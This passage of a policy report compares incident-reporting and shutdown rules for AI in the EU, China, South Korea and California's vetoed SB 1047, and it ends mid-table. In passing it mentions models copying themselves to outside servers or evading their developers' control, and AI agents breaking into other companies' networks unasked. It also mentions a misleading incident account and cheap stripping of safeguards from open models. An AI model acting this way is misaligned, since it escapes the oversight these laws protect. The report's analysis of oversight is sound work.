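| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious if it threatens lives or public safety, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activity; irreversible if recovery means, for instance, rebuilding specialised equipment or if essential records are gone |
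| Breach of fundamental rights | Serious violations that affect many people, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity |
| Harm to property | The owner can no longer use the item for its intended purpose, and the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price |
| Harm to the environment | Depends on the previous condition of the site and on the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage |

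Under the infrastructure test, a failure that blacked out a country for a day might not be irreversible if engineers could restore the power without replacing anything. It would then count only if it also caused one of the other outcomes, such as deaths or serious property damage. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, has a lower threshold, requiring only that an incident be capable of causing severe disruption. Under the draft, however, providers are to file a first report if they cannot establish within two days whether a disruption is irreversible.

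The draft's rule on fundamental rights seems narrower than the Act. Article 3(49) does not require a breach to affect many people, but the draft would exclude one-off and minor cases. That would spare regulators many individual complaints, but nobody would have to report a wrong decision until someone noticed a pattern, which an individual applicant usually cannot do.

Deployers must inform the provider "immediately" after identifying a serious incident, which the Commission interprets in the draft as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. The draft also requires providers to answer authorities' questions within 24 hours during an investigation. Its examples of changes that could spoil the evidence include replacing the components involved, overwriting datasets and modifying logs.

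Many incidents would also fall under other EU reporting laws. Article 73 reduces the duplication for providers of listed high-risk uses who already have equivalent reporting duties, for example under NIS2 or the EU's rules for financial firms. They report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73 and everything else under the other law. A similar exception applies to medical devices. For listed uses, the exception depends on the provider's own duties, so a software company that sells to an electricity grid operator presumably cannot rely on it just because the operator must report under NIS2.

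A single event can still require both a report to the data-protection authority within 72 hours under the GDPR and a separate report under Article 73. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have also had to report severe security incidents in products with digital elements, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The draft reporting form, which has five sections according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), includes a field for listing the other reports. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) describes a more ambitious remedy that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Companies would submit one notification that would count under several laws, through a portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

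### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The high-risk rules were due to start applying on August 2, 2026. By late 2025, the technical standards that companies needed and many of the national authorities were behind schedule, so the Commission proposed a delay. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original date.

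The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27), except for one paragraph on guidelines. The postponed provisions include the stop function in Article 14, the provider's duty to correct or recall a system in Article 20, and the deployer's duty to suspend use in Article 26. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

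The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 73, so the article formally took effect on August 2, 2026. It probably has nothing to apply to yet, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed Article 6, which contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

The amended Article 111 and the treatment of machinery also support this reading. Under Article 111, the Act, including Article 73, applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus moved machines with AI under the separate machinery law and requires the Commission to add equivalents of Article 73 and other high-risk rules to that law by August 2, 2028. The stated aim is to match the date when the high-risk rules for products begin.

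Article 73 imposes a duty on a category of products, and that duty cannot do much before the law defines the category. The article's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers did not want to delay it. Providers have no final official guidance on this point.

The exemption for older systems covers every copy of a type of system, including copies sold after the deadline, as long as the provider sold at least one unit before the deadline and leaves the design unchanged. A company could put a recruitment tool on sale in November 2027 and still be selling the same version years later without a stop function or a duty to report incidents. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

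### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the rules have applied since August 2, 2025. The strictest rules cover models with systemic risk, roughly those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

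Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including by simulating attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the models against theft and other security threats; and report serious incidents. Providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay," relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

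That sentence sets no limit in days and does not specify what a report must contain. The definition of a serious incident also fits models poorly, since it refers to a malfunction of an AI system and to harm that has already occurred. If someone steals a model's weights, nobody may have been hurt yet, and the theft is hard to match to any of the four outcomes. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) also found the Act unclear about how serious an incident must be. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that the duty covered the July 2026 incident that OpenAI reported to the AI Office but may not cover future ones.

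The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in most of the detail. In Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to report by fixed deadlines. The table compares these deadlines with those for high-risk systems.

| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
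|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |
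| Later reports | A complete report, with no fixed date | Updates every four weeks until the provider resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that |
| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary, but the Act's duty to report "without undue delay" is binding |

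The five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches is the Code's most useful addition. It applies to thefts of model weights and cyberattacks, which the Act's own definition may not cover. The period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough for the deadlines to apply.

The law firm act legal lists nine items that a complete report must contain. The first report covers seven of them: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that it was involved, the provider's response, and what the provider recommends that the authorities do. The provider notes anything that is still unknown.

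The remaining two can wait for the final report. One is an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs, the outputs and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. The other is any related pattern from the company's monitoring, which can include data on near misses. The Code therefore covers some information about near misses, but only after a serious incident has occurred.

The 60-day period for the final report starts only when the incident is over, and the company has considerable influence on when that is. The four-weekly updates partly make up for this, because the AI Office still receives regular information about a long incident.

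Companies may group similar incidents in one set of reports if they meet the deadline for the earliest incident. They must keep the records for at least five years. In November 2025 the Commission published a separate reporting form for these models. The lawyers at act legal expected the form to have a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, and imply that it lacks one.

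Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires a stop button like the one in Article 14. Under the nearest equivalent, another commitment in the Code, signatories that find a model's systemic risk unacceptable must take appropriate measures, such as withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. As with most of these clauses, the developer makes the first judgement.

### The Code's legal status and the AI Office's powers

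Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident deadlines, and Meta refused to sign.

In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate, so signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that does not sign must still obey Article 55 and show the AI Office another adequate way of complying.

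The Omnibus clarified the Code's status and somewhat weakened it. According to one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law), such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. Following the Code helps a company's case, but the regulator does not have to accept that the company has complied. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and make it valid throughout the EU.

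Missing the five-day limit is therefore not automatically a breach of the Act. The legal question would be whether the company reported without undue delay. The AI Office would probably judge this by the Code's limits, and a signatory would struggle to argue that a deadline it had accepted was unreasonable. The AI Office could find it harder to make a company that had not signed report stolen weights, because the Act's definition may not cover the theft.

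The Commission could not enforce the duties during the first year they applied. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On August 29, 2026, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information about systemic risks, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). More than 30 companies received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though the Commission did not publish the full list.

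*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission does not trust the reporting duty to have provided that information.

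Several civil-society groups and members of the European Parliament want the Commission to go further and, if necessary, use its full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market. In the open letter that Uuk summarises, they also argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check those claims.

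The scope of the powers is also uncertain. The duties depend on a company placing a model on the EU market, and Huxiu sees a gap for models still in testing. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even some models that a company never releases publicly.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems, as opposed to models. These are AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for the latter in areas such as critical infrastructure and regulated products. If such a system is high-risk, its provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority in the country where the provider is established.

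The AI Office has strong investigative powers over these systems. It can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question staff, order access to the system and require the company to preserve data. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses. Regulators could use such powers to check a misleading account like the one Cruise gave.

On-site inspections cover only premises in the EU, while most of the leading developers are American. The inspection powers also cover only AI systems, so for a model on its own the AI Office has to rely on requests for information and its own evaluations.

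### One incident under both sets of rules

A hypothetical case shows how the two sets of deadlines interact. A software company sells a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, a high-risk use under the Act. It built the system on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, whose developer, another company, has signed the Code. The system went on sale in January 2028, after the high-risk rules took effect, and an ambulance service in Belgium uses it.

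| Date in 2028 | Call-ranking system | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The system ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint, and the caller dies | |
| March 3 | The ambulance service reviews the call and identifies a serious incident. It suspends use and informs the software company and the Belgian authority | |
| March 6 | The software company checks its logs, suspects a link and files an incomplete report the same day | |
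| March 10 | The software company traces the error to a recent update of the model and tells the developer | The developer learns that its model was involved |
| March 13 | Outer limit for the software company's report, 10 days after March 3, and for the authority's measures, seven days after March 6 | |
| March 16 | | The developer files its first report, four days before its 10-day limit |
| April 13 | | The developer sends an update, four weeks after the first report |
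| May 4 | | The developer releases a corrected model and resolves the incident |
| July 3 | | Last day for the final report, 60 days after May 4 |

The software company had to report immediately on March 6, when it suspected a link to the death. It could not have waited until March 13, because the 10 days were only the outer limit. If it wanted to replace the faulty model during its investigation, it had to tell the authority first. It would also be wise to keep a copy of the old version and the logs.

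The developer's deadline depended on what other companies told it. Article 73 did not require the software company to inform the developer, and if the company had said nothing, the 10 days might not have started. The Belgian authority had to notify the Commission about the death, so the AI Office could have learned of it through that notification. The office could then have asked the developer about it, but only if the first report had named the model or someone at the office had connected the death to it.

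If one company had built both the model and the system, both reports would have gone to the AI Office. It would also have been much harder for the company to claim that it learned only on March 10 that the model was involved.

If the death had happened in December 2026, the developer would still have had to report it, but the ambulance service would have had no duty under the Act to suspend use, and the software company would almost certainly not have had to report it under Article 73.

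A system that went on sale in November 2027 could still be exempt from those duties in March 2028, unless its design had changed significantly after the high-risk rules took effect. The Omnibus leaves unclear whether replacing the underlying model counts as such a change. If the provider had intended the system for public ambulance services, the exemption would end by August 2, 2030.

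## Duties to stop, correct and report in China and South Korea, 2023 to 2026

China has required companies to stop, correct and report unlawful output from generative AI since August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. China's shortest reporting deadline, one hour, comes from a 2025 cybersecurity rule that covers all kinds of networks. South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to set up an incident-response system and leaves most of the detail to lower-level rules.

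### China's duty to stop and correct

Seven Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures on generative AI in July 2023. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including those companies sell through programming interfaces. They exempt research, development and internal use that never reaches the public, according to AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

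Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must "promptly" stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model (for instance by training it further) and report to the authorities. If a user uses the service to break the law, the provider must act against that user, with measures ranging from a warning to ending the service. It must also keep the records and report the case.

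The Chinese duty to correct the model is unusual. Article 20 of the EU Act lets a provider withdraw a faulty system instead of repairing it. The Chinese duty to stop applies only to the content, not to the model. Article 13 of the Chinese text also requires "safe, stable, and sustained services", which gives a provider some reason not to shut down the whole service over one bad answer.

Illegal content includes incitement to overturn the socialist system, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. A chatbot's political answer can therefore trigger the same duty as bomb-making instructions. A model that copied itself to an outside server might produce no illegal content, and so might not trigger the duty.

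Article 14 sets no deadline in hours or days and doesn't list what a report must contain. Penalties come mostly from other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can issue warnings or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Services that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These requirements give Chinese regulators leverage over AI companies, much as permits gave California leverage over Cruise.

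### Reports within one to four hours

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, set fixed deadlines for reporting incidents in measures it issued in September 2025. The measures took effect on November 1, 2025, and bind "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one in China. They also cover foreign companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

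The full English text in CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* sets three limits:

- Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as the systems behind a power grid, have one hour to tell the agency that oversees them and the police.
- Central government bodies and their affiliates have two hours to tell their own cyberspace office.
- All other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office.

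An AI company would normally have four hours to report an incident, unless the authorities had designated its systems as critical. For the two highest grades of incident, the agency that oversees critical infrastructure must alert national authorities within 30 minutes, and a provincial office must do so within an hour.

An incident's grade depends on the damage it causes, and meeting any one of a grade's thresholds is enough. The figures below come from Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) and Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025).

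| | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal data leaked | Over 1 million | Over 10 million | Over 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | Over 5 million yuan ($700,000) | Over 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) | Over 100 million yuan ($14 million) |
| Complete outage of critical infrastructure | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Outage of its main functions | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
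| People who lost water, power or another essential service | Over 100,000 | Over 1 million | Over 10 million |

Incidents below these thresholds are classed as "general". The translated text requires reports only for the three higher grades, and Mayer Brown reads the measures the same way, although Latham & Watkins reads them as requiring reports of general incidents too.

The operator is responsible for grading the incident once it becomes aware of it. The measures don't specify when the reporting period starts, though Latham & Watkins thinks it probably runs from awareness. If so, a company with a four-hour deadline that spends three hours counting stolen records has one hour left to report.

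The first report only needs to identify the organisation and the affected system and state when and where the incident happened, its type and grade, the damage and the response so far. Causes, likely developments and leads on the attacker can come later. CBL Translations gives a 24-hour deadline for these additions, while both law firms write only "promptly". A final report on causes, responsibility and lessons is due within 30 days after the incident ends.

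Network operators must also require their security and maintenance contractors, by contract or other means, to report incidents to them. This requirement may not cover a company that only licenses a model to an operator.

The measures set no fines of their own and rely on the penalties in China's cybersecurity and data laws. If a late, incomplete or false report leads to serious harm, the company and the individuals responsible face heavier penalties. A company that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time may get a lighter penalty or none. Unlike in the US aviation system, the authorities that impose the penalties also decide whether to reduce or waive them.

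### How far the cybersecurity deadlines reach AI

The measures never mention AI. They define an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or data and negatively affects the country, society or the economy. The causes covered include attacks, human error and software defects, so a chatbot company has the same duties as any other online business.

If such a company finds that someone has copied the conversations of two million identifiable users, the incident is "relatively major" and the company must report it to the provincial office within four hours. That deadline doesn't apply to the more dangerous case of its chatbot giving a user a recipe for nerve gas, because no network or data is harmed. The company must then report under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, which requires only that it do so "promptly".

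Theft of a model's weights would probably count as a reportable incident if the direct loss exceeded 5 million yuan. It would probably also count if the authorities treated the weights as "important data", a legal category, because any loss of such data makes an incident at least "relatively major". When an AI agent breaks into another company's network, that company must report the break-in if the damage is large enough. It is unclear whether the agent's developer must report it too.

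Since January 2025, a separate regulation on network data has required companies to report, within 24 hours, security defects in their network products or services that threaten national security or the public interest, according to Latham & Watkins. That could include a flaw in an AI service that nobody has yet exploited.

### Emergency plans and "one-click control"

China's guidance on AI emergencies is more ambitious than its binding rules. Much of it comes from TC260, a standards committee under the CAC.

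| Text | Legal force | What it contains on emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Stop illegal content, correct the model, report promptly |
| Incident reporting measures (2025) | Binding | Report within one, two or four hours |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025 | Binding | General provisions on monitoring and assessing AI risks |
| Standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended | A rapid-response mechanism and an emergency plan |
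| TC260 emergency response guide (2025) | Guidance | Incident categories, severity grades and steps for each stage |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Guidance | Ways to halt a system in extreme situations |

The Framework comes closest to a shutdown clause. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the Framework suggests "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations", to guard against losing control of an AI system. The Framework also recommends that people keep the final decision. The law does not require companies to have a one-click control, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Four months after the first version of the Framework, TC260 published a draft list of needed standards, and some of them, on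 labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025.

TC260 wrote the emergency response guide to help companies carry out the Interim Measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including data leaks, cyberattacks and breaches of content rules, and into four grades of severity. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes the guide's four stages: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The guide also recommends automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

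The standard may be more binding than its label, "recommended", suggests. Zhang and colleagues write that a service must meet it before public release, with documents that include tests for 31 kinds of risk and a sound plan for monitoring. The translators' introduction to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, however, questions how far officials can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

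The 31 risks mostly concern content, discrimination, fair business and individual rights. A February 2024 draft of the requirements had also directed developers to watch for models that could copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require developers to test for such dangers before release and to maintain a frontier safety policy, a plan that ties specific safeguards to dangerous capabilities. They cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had voluntarily published the results of risk evaluations.

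Chinese authorities relied on warnings and restrictions, rather than duties to stop, correct and report, in responding to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. China's computer emergency center warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete emails or core business data. Regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and an industry alliance advised organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut down risky behaviour immediately. Restricting users was probably the quickest option for open-source software that runs on their own machines, but it did little to limit use by private companies and individuals.

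Zhang and colleagues note that by early 2026 China's national legislature had not passed a law specifically to regulate AI, although the State Council, China's cabinet, had included AI legislation in its 2023 and 2024 work plans.

### South Korea's response system for the largest models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. This is true only of national laws, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025 and California's since January 1, 2026.

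Article 32 is the central provision. According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, it requires companies with AI systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

The rest comes from a presidential decree, ministerial notices and guidelines, the three lower levels of rules that Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* sets out in order. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* says that, to be covered, a model must also be state of the art and have the potential for widespread, significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

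For models that meet all three conditions, Eichen describes an incident-response system with several parts. The developer must:

- define what counts as a safety incident, and monitor for incidents and early signs of them
- appoint a response team with varied expertise that is independent of the company's business interests
- write procedures for every stage, from recognising an incident to reviewing it afterwards, and train staff to use them
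- notify the ministry within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, send a first response report within seven days and a report on the resolution within 15 days

Incidents can include harmful output, leaks of personal information, major malfunctions and loss of control. These categories cover the nerve-gas recipe that falls outside China's fixed deadlines. The 15-day limit looks optimistic because it can expire before the incident is over, which the EU Code's limit for final reports cannot.

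The 24-hour deadline may not be binding. The September 2025 draft of the notice on safety duties required a report seven days after a serious incident, so the 24-hour figure probably comes from the guidelines, which are not binding. The notice was still a draft on August 24, 2026, when the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, asked the ministry to delay it until work on revising the Act was finished. The law had then been in effect for seven months, and developers clearly had to run a response system, but how quickly they had to report incidents was still unsettled.

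Developers must also send documentation of their safety measures to the ministry within three months of determining that a model qualifies, and again within a month if a change increases the risk. California requires developers to publish a similar document, but Eichen mentions only submission to the ministry.

The Korean rules on stopping a system apply to a different category, high-impact AI, which covers uses such as health care, energy supply, hiring and loans. Under the guidelines, developers of these systems build in an emergency stop, and the companies that use them must be able to pause, restart or disable them. The EU makes a similar distinction. But in many sectors, a Korean system generally doesn't count as high-impact if a qualified person properly reviews its output and makes the final decision. A company can therefore avoid the stop requirement through human review, whereas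 the EU Act requires both human oversight and a means of stopping the system.

### Fines and the Korean grace period

The Korean ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to delay fines, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The grace period lasts at least a year, so the first fines could come in late January 2027. During that time the ministry can still demand data, carry out inspections and order corrections. It plans to investigate only in exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

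The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is trivial for a company that can afford to train a model above the threshold. AlgeriaTech lists refusing an inspection and ignoring a corrective order among the finable violations. If that list is complete, a developer that hides an incident may face no fine unless the ministry finds out and orders a correction, and the developer then disobeys. Chinese authorities can suspend a service for serious violations of the Interim Measures, which is a much bigger threat to most companies than a fine of that size.

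### Fast reports or prepared companies

China's four-hour reporting deadline brings officials in while an attack may still be under way, when they can warn other networks or help contain it. South Korea puts more weight on preparing for incidents, and requires companies to have a trained team and written procedures. China's binding measures encourage emergency plans mainly by promising leniency, and leave most of the detail to guidance.

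A network operator can usually tell quickly that a system is down, but it may take days of reading logs to work out whether a model has evaded its developer's control or helped someone build a weapon. Under a four-hour limit, developers would either file reports with almost no content in such cases or routinely delay deciding that an incident has occurred. South Korea's 24-hour notice followed by fuller reports seems to suit these cases better, though for now it lacks firm legal force.

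China's deadlines apply even to a small chatbot company if enough data leaks, while South Korea's Article 32 covers only state-of-the-art models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a smaller model caused a serious accident in South Korea, its developer would have to report it only if another law, such as one on personal data, required it.

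## California's vetoed SB 1047 and its shutdown mandate, 2024

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the developer of a frontier model to be able to shut the whole model down. None of the laws in the EU, China and South Korea requires this. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco had introduced the bill that February, and the Assembly approved it by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

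The bill would also have required developers to publish a safety plan, hire outside auditors and report incidents within 72 hours.

### Covered models and critical harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 operations and used computing power costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

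From 2027, a state agency could have changed the thresholds for operations but not the dollar amounts, which only rose with inflation. The $100 million floor would have protected smaller companies as computing became cheaper, but it would also have kept the agency from adding a dangerous model that cost less than that to train. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of 10^26 operations. The bill therefore probably covered no model that existed when lawmakers debated it.

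Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following if a covered model caused or "materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
- the same level of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence
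- other comparably grave harms to public safety and security

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties".

### The duty to be able to shut down

SB 1047 would have required a developer to have the shutdown capability in place before training a covered model, because a full shutdown included stopping the training run. It also included stopping the model and its derivatives if the developer controlled them.

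Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and modified copies, such as those with tools added or safeguards removed. Read literally, the definition covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would leave out most fine-tuned versions. This looks like a drafting mistake. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August text, describes a derivative as a copy or a modified version.

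The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol that described in detail when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish the protocol but could redact passages to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information. The state's Attorney General could demand the full text. The developer also had to follow the protocol, so if it had committed to shutting down any model that copied itself to an outside server, it would have had to do so.

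Two other clauses limited a developer's ability to avoid this by promising very little. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it, and a court judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care could compare its protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The bill also prohibited developers from offering a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that discovered such a risk after release would presumably have had to withdraw the model, even if its protocol did not cover that situation.

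The bill required a developer shutting down a model to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It left the developer to decide whether that risk outweighed the danger of leaving the model running.

The bill also let the developer decide how to build the shutdown capability, and it did not define "promptly" or require practice shutdowns. From 2026, however, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year, including its shutdown capability.

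The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused injury, death, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) interpreted this limit, which lawmakers added at Anthropic's request, as barring the Attorney General from suing at all until critical harm had occurred or was imminent. The final text seems to allow earlier lawsuits. It limits penalties but lists court orders separately, so the Attorney General could probably have asked a judge to make a developer build a missing shutdown capability before anyone was hurt.

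An earlier version of the bill expressly allowed courts to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model's weights. The final version mentioned only "injunctive or declaratory relief", under which a judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown. No state official could have ordered one without going to court.

### The parallel duty on data centres

The bill would also have placed a separate shutdown duty on operators of large computing clusters, such as cloud companies that rent out chips. This duty would have applied to clusters that could theoretically perform at least 10^20 operations a second and whose machines exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits a second. Running at its theoretical maximum, the smallest such cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

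When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to verify the customer's identity and assess whether the customer planned to train one. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using "to train or operate models". Penalties started at $50,000 and could reach $10 million for a series of related violations.

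This duty would have provided a second way to stop a model if the developer could not or would not, though the bill did not specify when an operator should step in. *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, from the California Chamber of Commerce, called the requirements unreasonable, partly because operators would have to predict what customers intended to do. That is a fair complaint about having to assess customers' intentions, but the shutdown duty seems much less onerous, since a cloud company can already cut off a customer who stops paying.

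### The 72-hour incident report

SB 1047 would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. New York later adopted the reasonable-belief trigger in almost the same words.

An event counted if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm through one of the following:

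- a model doing something on its own that no user had requested
- theft, misuse, accidental release or escape of the model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm

The bill's definition of an incident didn't require anyone to be hurt, so it covered many near misses that the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes. It could also have covered an AI agent that broke into another company's network without being told to, as some did in summer 2026. But the word "demonstrably" was open to dispute. If an unknown thief had copied a model's weights, the developer could have claimed that nothing yet showed an increased risk of mass casualties.

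The bill did not list what a report had to contain, require a follow-up report, or set a deadline for the Attorney General to respond.

### What a full shutdown involves

Stopping a training run is fairly easy. Engineers often pause them to fix faults, and they save the weights at intervals, so an interruption loses only the work since the last save.

A model in public use is harder to stop because many copies run at the same time, often in several data centres. The developer has to block new requests, end those in progress and halt any agents partway through a task. It also has to find the copies outside the public service, such as versions fine-tuned for particular customers, test versions and copies its staff use to write code. Without an accurate list of all the copies, it cannot know whether the shutdown is complete.

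The final bill left it unclear whether a developer had to be able to shut down copies of its model that a cloud company ran in its own data centres and sold access to. An early version expressly included computers that someone else provided by agreement, but the final version referred only to models "controlled by a developer" and did not define control.

The bill required the copies to stop running but did not require the developer to delete the weights, so the developer could fix the fault and restart the model.

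A shutdown also stops products that rely on the model, unless their makers have a substitute. The developer could move customers to an older model, but that model might have had to stop too, because the bill's definition of a full shutdown included "all covered model derivatives" under the developer's control and did not limit these to derivatives of the model that had failed. Developers would also have had difficulty weighing the effects on critical infrastructure, because a developer may not know that a hospital depends on its model through another company's software.

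### Why the mandate excluded released weights

A developer cannot shut down a model whose weights it has published, because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argued that lawmakers needed to understand how a shutdown switch could work for open models before requiring one.

A developer could release the model with software that checks for a stop signal, but users could remove that software. Brookings notes that people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and the stop-signal check would probably be no harder to remove.

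Lawmakers dealt with this problem by changing the definition of a full shutdown twice, as the committee's analysis and Brookings describe.

| Version | What the developer had to be able to stop | Effect on released weights |
|---|---|---|
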